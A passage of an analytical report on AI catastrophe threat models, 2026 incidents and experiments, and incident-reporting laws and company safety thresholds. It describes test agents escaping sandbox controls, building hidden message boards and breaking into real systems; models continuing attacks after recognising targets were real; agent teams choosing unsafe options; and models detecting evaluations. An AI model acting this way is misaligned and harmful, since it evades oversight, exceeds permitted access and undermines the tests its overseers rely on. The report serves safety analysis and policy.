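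Culture has also depended on people to spread its ideas. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so an idea could spread because these systems tend to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

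States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most government revenue comes from AI companies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police would remove that check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started.

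Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems could make one another worse just as easily as they could correct one another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but it would make people depend more than ever on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying against restrictions and on advertising that makes AI more acceptable. A country that restrains AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't.

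None of this requires a plot by AI systems or a sudden jump in their abilities. There may be a point of no return, but people could pass it without anything remarkable happening.

### Sorting the threat models

A single heading such as Chin's "gradual loss of control" can obscure the difference between Kasirzadeh's model and that of Kulveit and colleagues. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the triggering event would cause a catastrophe in a society in good condition, and whether the conditions would cause one without such an event.

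| Role of the trigger | Threat models |
|---|---|
| The trigger is enough | A superintelligence that already has the means attacks humanity; somebody releases a virus that even well-prepared hospitals could not contain |
| Trigger and preconditions are both needed | The perfect storm of 2040; a nuclear crisis after AI has exposed hidden missiles; bad news in a market full of AI agents that all react alike; a coup in a country where machines have replaced soldiers |
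| No trigger is needed | Gradual disempowerment; a slow concentration of wealth and power among the owners of AI |

Calling a trigger "enough" here means only that society doesn't have to become weaker first. Strictly speaking, no trigger is enough by itself, since a superintelligence could not attack if nobody had built it.

Some threat models can involve triggers, preconditions or both, depending on their details. A virus that good hospitals could contain becomes catastrophic only after governments have closed wards, so it needs preconditions as well as a release. The attack in *AI 2027* also needs preconditions, because the AI must first automate the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and then die out through pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict. A war usually starts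 on a particular day, so part of Critch's forecast involves triggers.

Whether a catastrophe requires a trigger, accumulated conditions, or both affects what prevention can achieve. When a trigger is enough, its conversion probability is close to one, and people can reduce the risk mainly by making the trigger less likely. When both are needed, people can reduce the risk by making either the trigger or the conditions less likely. When no trigger is needed, blocking every dangerous event would leave the risk unchanged.

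### Does the AI have to be misaligned?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his self-described very rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and land, and their AI systems could invest the income for them. Human buyers would still decide which films and books made money. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them of it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

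Even if Davidson is right, most people could lose their influence without any trigger, because he accepts that market competition could concentrate power without anyone seizing it. His objection is more about who ends up with power than about how most people lose it.

Ownership may also protect people less than he suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose cautious owners hold half of all wealth and earn 10% a year, while owners who let their AI systems act freely earn 20%. After twenty years the cautious owners would be nearly seven times richer, but their share would have fallen from half to about 15%. Davidson describes a similar process in his attempt to make the best case for the threat model. About twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who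 increasingly prefer flattering AI systems to truthful ones. People also come to accept AI systems that spend resources on projects of no value to humans, and those who object control less of the economy each year.

Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but it involves AI that is at least mildly misaligned. He doubts that mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI system that does exactly what a company asks is aligned in one common sense, and the company may ask it to replace human staff as fast as its competitors do. Davidson assumes that aligned AI systems would also warn people honestly about where such choices lead. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much stronger if alignment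 means only obedience.

Davidson also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual danger leaves time to study it with the help of better AI. But waiting depends on people keeping their ability to respond, which they would lose under this threat model. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments that always deal with the most visible crisis gradually lose the specialists who could recognise a slower one. In Sahoo's simulation, the usual safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from data on real governments, so they only illustrate the argument.

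### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for scenarios in which feedback only makes matters worse, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. People already resist AI through strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

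The criticism is slightly unfair, since both scenarios include resistance. In Kasirzadeh's, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but in their scenario AI-equipped police prevent either from succeeding. Jedlička is right that neither scenario seriously considers what would happen if resistance worked.

His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and industrialisation continued. Employers also still needed workers, which gave later trade unions leverage when they went on strike. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove that leverage, so strikes would have to succeed before AI had replaced most of the strikers.

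Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent, but the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Some countries might therefore keep people in important roles for much longer. Whether they could do so indefinitely depends on how large an economic and military advantage other countries gained, which neither side estimates.

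Jedlička also proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. Fear of losing their jobs or freedom could lead them to stop or redirect AI development before the technology they fear exists. If so, a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it. People might also fight one another over AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work to it.

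He concedes that disempowerment could proceed quietly for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. The revolutions Kuran describes began similarly, after years in which people had hidden their discontent. An uprising might restore people's influence. But if AI systems already ran the power grid, the food supply and the police, a fight over who controlled them could also cut off electricity and food. The uprising would then trigger a collapse like the one Kasirzadeh describes.

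## What do AI incidents and experiments show so far?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the only evidence comes from smaller events. In 2026 there were several near misses and a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and researchers published experiments on how groups of AI agents fail. For each, we can ask what the trigger was, which conditions made it dangerous, and what people could have seen beforehand.

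### An old flaw in most of the web

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that government agencies and media organisations were among those that responded, and that many operators took their sites offline as a precaution.

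The trigger people feared was a wave of attacks on unpatched servers. The conditions for it included flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers found several of the bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the software. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. Then in 2026, security researchers at Calif built working attacks with some help from AI.

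So people had seen the dangerous condition two years in advance and misjudged it, though their judgement may have been right in 2024. AI then made it easier to turn an obscure bug into an attack, so a harmless flaw became serious even though the code hadn't changed. Anyone who keeps a list of preconditions therefore has to reassess old entries whenever AI improves.

According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. But the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

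Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded at first. An SC Media UK headline described the position in late October: *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. At about the same time, the security specialist Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no real breaches. The publicly available attack programs didn't work, and the researchers who had working ones kept them private. Sanabria wrote that "we lucked out", but only "so far". On 4 November, Ferreira's headline reported a new attack that "ravages servers", so this luck may not have lasted long.

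In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks in October doesn't show that it had, because the hurried fixes may have prevented them. It would help to know whether attackers also left alone the servers whose owners did nothing. If so, the difficulty of the attack probably explains the lack of mass attacks better than the fixes do.

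The flaws were also interchangeable to some extent. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another flaw within a week of the emergency release, and in November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported one that reopened the same route. Each flaw had to be fixed, but the old code and outdated servers were still in place when the next one was found.

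### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", meaning a harmful but survivable incident that should move people to act.

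The incident is hard to trace to a single trigger. Many agents were working at once, and they had found a way to leave each other messages even though they were supposed to work separately. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team closed one of their routes. The team later rebuilt the affected service, which happened to delete the messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, so removing the immediate cause had delayed them by a few days at most.

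The test conditions explain more than the trigger does. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In later experiments, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Few preconditions in this report are as specific. OpenAI could have counted its unsolved tasks at any time, but it would have been harder to guess what the count meant.

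OpenAI also had a direct warning. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Carlucci and colleagues had described a hypothetical company in which a warning sits in a queue, and OpenAI's account nearly confirms that this happened at a real one.

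OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be too optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after studying what the agents had done.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in its own records. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

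Four of the six runs happened because the fictional company a model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. This trigger was as accidental as the wrong turn in Sarajevo. The open connection was a precondition, and a routine check before the tests would have found it. The targets' poor security was another, since the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

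Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The risk was not independent across runs, because one coincidence of names accounted for four of the six. If it had been, a company that made 10,000 runs would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one break-in. The count of six was also too low. Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that Anthropic later found another case, from January, that its first review had missed.

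Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That describes the open connection well but the models' behaviour less well. In all four runs against the company with the unlucky name, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. A newer model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the opposite view. Only the newest model stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with improvement but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not designed as a comparison.

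### More attacks on the same weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency found that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

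Japan's figures are consistent with this. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. The PHP flaws can't explain the increase, because the count ended the day before the first known attempts to exploit them. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many did, or how much harm each breach caused.

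When attacks take less effort, triggers become more common. If attempted break-ins at a hospital rose from ten a year to eighty, each with a 1% chance of success, the hospital's yearly chance of a breach would rise from about 10% to 55%, even if its security stayed the same.

In a speech quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger came from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" and not from new AI methods of attack. NCSC's *Cyber chief* adds that buying "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed. Those organisations could have seen this years ago, as most security specialists probably did.

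Like the analysts who ranked unstable countries, the NCSC knew who was vulnerable long before it knew when the attacks would come. When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September.

The finding that AI adds nothing new may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

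### When nobody in the team is responsible

Experiments can separate conditions from triggers more cleanly than incidents can, because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest constant. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine agents built on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

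In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety target. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each comes to $1,445 per patient.

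Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. When the agents instead built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, so a model's good result on one job did not predict a good result on the other.

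Each programmer did its own part and left the safety of the whole program to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. There was no trigger in the usual sense. Teams less often tested the finished sepsis program on patient data, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three differences, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

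Letting the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. For the sepsis program, this combination brought the teams back to the single agents' level.

The division of work was thus a latent condition in Reason's sense, and a company that tested only single agents would have missed it. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and real jobs don't always force a choice between safety and cost. It supports the claim that a team can be less safe than its members, but it can't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

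Agents that serve different people have similar trouble. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, and compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models from three developers. The table gives results for two of the models when the agents in a team could message one another.

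| Shared resource | What the percentages measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

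In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams sharing the computing budget often did less. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10% when the number of agents rose from four to sixteen. Failures in the clinic often had causes other than missing information. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to get a patient with scattered records an appointment in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

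The remedy that worked depended on the setting. Adding a team leader improved the use of the computing budget, but in the meal and trip bookings, letting only a leader confirm the booking was no better than trying again. Blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages did help. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed attempts then succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just repeated them. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent. So the conditions were easy to change once identified, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents that meet by chance in a shared system may have no leader or common instructions.

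A third experiment comes closer to a powder keg. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on GPT models choose between two roads after receiving a tip about the route. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip too, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In groups that also included people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's journeys averaged 44.

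The sentence was the trigger, and the agents' similarity was the precondition. The Bank of England worries about the same danger in trading agents, though here it occurred on a small scale and caused only a traffic jam. A supervisor could have seen beforehand that the agents shared a model, but would have had to test the sentence to learn its effect.

### Do people hand over their judgement?

Gradual disempowerment has no trigger to look for, so the evidence has to come from trends. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The study used AI to rate each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

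Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. There was evidence in 0.048% of conversations that people's grasp of reality had actually been harmed, and in 0.018% that they had taken actions that did not seem to be truly their own. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it.

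Even a low rate can affect many people. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily.

Small rating errors can also distort rates this low. If the AI rater marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with people's and found that more than 95% were within one step of each other, but this is not a strict test on a scale with only four steps. The ratings could also miss severe cases, since people who come to regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

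The rise in moderate and severe cases is more worrying than how common they are. Among conversations that users chose to rate, these cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Users also gave them a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people might make the problem worse. But Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the rise. Different people may have started sending ratings, or users may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters.

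Even a confirmed rise would be weak evidence for the threat model of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns people's influence over economies and states. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and did not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless it affected a person's beliefs, values or actions. Their figures might therefore miss a ministry whose staff could no longer work without AI. They suggest one possible link that nobody has measured yet: teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while expressing their human members' values less and less faithfully.

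### From small incidents to a catastrophe

The PHP flaws, OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's four make six near misses, none of which ended in catastrophe. This is weak evidence that near misses rarely do. Suppose each of the six could have led to a catastrophe. Even if the probability were as high as 39% each time, all six would still end harmlessly about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the probability was below 1%, we would need about 300 harmless near misses in a row.

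Most of the six incidents could not have killed millions of people however badly they had gone, so they provide little evidence about whether the conversion probability is high or low.

The incidents are much better evidence about the first steps towards a catastrophe than about the later ones. Suppose that, for a loss of control to become a catastrophe, agents must escape a test, stay out of control once people notice, and then do enormous harm. If an analyst had guessed 10% for each step, the total would have been 0.1%. Agents did escape a test in July 2026, so the first figure becomes 100% and the total rises tenfold, to 1%. The new total still depends on two guesses that the incident did not test. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its staff traced the alert, and the agents had been looking for answers to a test, not trying to take over anything.

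People also find near misses only when they look for them. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and at least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first review would not otherwise have known. If more companies search their records next year, the number of known incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse.

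## What does policy built on triggers achieve, and what does it miss?

Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to a government, instead of leaving the companies to search their own records and publish what they find. What a company must report and which dangers it must plan for depend on how the law defines a catastrophe. California and New York define a catastrophe as a single event.

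### What the laws count

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

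The threshold of fifty victims is far below the several million deaths in Chin's definition. The low number is an advantage, because a law that applied only to disasters on Chin's scale would produce no reports until it was too late to use them. The rest of the definition excludes more. If a person directs an AI agent through a cyberattack, the attack has human oversight, so it seems to fall outside the definition even if it causes billions of dollars in damage. Harm that builds up over years is also excluded, because it does not arise from an incident.

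An earlier draft of California's law, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law halved the threshold but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", so it covers smaller disasters but not a series of connected ones.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. If trading agents all sold at once, as the Bank of England fears, and cut the value of shares by $50 billion, that loss alone would not be a catastrophe under New York's law.

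The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk separately from a serious incident, for which one death is enough. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, for example through harm to public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition has no minimum number of victims and does not mention an event. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a passage explaining the Act's purpose, includes damage to democratic processes and adds that the risk grows as more people use a model.

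| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks a company must plan for | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Large-scale harm from the most capable models, with no minimum and no single event |
| Smallest harm it must report | Any injury, if the company lost control of the model | One death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of fundamental rights |
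| Time to report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The European rules may be narrower in practice than on paper. The code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the Act, names four risks that they must always assess. They must also look for others, and the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives concentration of power and threats to democratic processes as examples. Each company largely decides how hard to look for these other risks.

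### A thousand harms below the line

Suppose a thousand unrelated groups each make a chemical weapon with an AI model's help, and each group kills 50 people. Fifty thousand people die, but no single attack meets the American threshold of more than 50 deaths.

Companies in California and New York also have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury from loss of control of a model, death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The thousand attacks are misuse rather than loss of control, so the developer would probably have nothing to report. A state lawyer could argue that after the first few attacks, a larger one was clearly foreseeable. That seems right, and it would oblige the company to address the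 danger in its published plan, but not to report the attacks that had already happened.

The result changes if the harms are of a different kind.

| Rule | A thousand unrelated attacks, each killing 50 people | A thousand losses of control, each seriously injuring one person | A thousand public bodies that can no longer work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no report | A report on each within 15 days | No report |
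| RAISE Act | Probably no report | A report on each within 72 hours | No report |
| EU code | A report on each within 10 days, or a shared one | A report on each within 15 days, or a shared one | No report, but perhaps an assessment of systemic risk |

The American laws count small harms only when a company has lost control of its model. California's earlier draft would have done better if a single group had carried out all the attacks, because the attacks together would have formed a scheme, but it would have made no difference if a thousand separate groups had carried them out.

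The EU's AI Office would learn of all 50,000 deaths. Companies can combine similar incidents in one report, which may help officials see that they are connected. Under the code, reports should also include any pattern the company has noticed that may be linked to the incident, including data on near misses. None of the three rules would lead to a report about the public bodies, because nothing happens to them on any particular day.

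What the reports contain also matters. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. These details record the trigger, but the form does not have to mention how many people were monitoring the model or whether anyone had raised a warning a month earlier. The European code requires companies to investigate causes. Its drafters want companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. If James Reason was right about latent conditions, the European reports will be much more useful than California's for preventing the next accident.

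Still, California's reports will begin to supply the record of past events that AI lacks. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. But the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers won't be able to compare cases as Greenwood and colleagues did.

The clearest gain is that a prosecutor can tell whether a company has published a plan and reported a death on time. Enforcement is weaker than the duties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company big enough to face the main duties. New York had planned fines of up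 to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Thresholds in company rules

Companies' own rules apply earlier, before anyone is harmed. Most are if-then commitments: if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or develops it further. SB 53 now requires large developers to define such capability thresholds, though the leading companies already had them.

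A dangerous capability is a precondition that develops gradually, but a threshold treats it as an event. A company's special duties begin on the day its model crosses the threshold. The European code similarly has companies choose "trigger points" for running extra tests, such as a certain amount of training, but these are not triggers of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include filters that block dangerous exchanges and protection against theft of the model's weights.

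Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if the resources that effectively go into a model normally grow ninefold a year, they would have to grow 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. Anthropic would then have to judge whether the increase came from automation or from extra staff and computing power. To do that, it would have to estimate what would have happened without automation, while progress was faster than it had ever seen.

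A third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. It depends on both what the systems can do and how people use them. It comes closest of Anthropic's thresholds to measuring the slow growth of dependence, though for now it mostly concerns AI used inside AI companies.

### Looser promises and new reports

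Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and turned some of its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, without lowering the safeguards it already had. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

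In exchange, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models rather than only their capabilities. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, change log).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas of capability. OpenAI describes a "High" capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up new routes. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and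 now handles it through measures such as its terms of use. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore made some of their strictest promises depend on what their rivals do. None of these thresholds measures competition between developers, but competition now helps determine whether the companies will act on them, so a trigger-based rule can fail because of a precondition it leaves out.

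In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last requirement matters most here, because a slow loss of influence that people could still reverse at every stage until the final one would qualify only once it was too late to reverse.

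### Arguing about the line

Thresholds let a company respond quickly when a result is clear, or when it is willing to act without a clear result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reported that by October, members of the public were using GPT-6 Astra to read centuries-old coded letters. OpenAI may have found adequate safeguards in the meantime, or the threshold may have constrained the company less than the announcement suggested.

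Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This is a sensible way to handle a disputed threshold, because the company did the extra work without having to settle the dispute first.

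Legal definitions cause the same difficulty. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised it for this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and proposed one that includes near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

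OpenAI's agents did not kill or injure anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so only SB 53's deception category could apply. Lawyers would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether this showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and whether the test was designed to bring out such behaviour, in which case the law would exempt it. Each question could take longer to settle than the 15 days the company has to report.

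A numerical threshold avoids such arguments but can go out of date. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The code's drafters wrote its rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. California's Department of Technology must review every year which models and developers the law should cover. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the single-incident requirement will stay unless the legislature changes it.

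The most serious problem with capability thresholds may be that models can recognise the tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In 96% of cases in a British government test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

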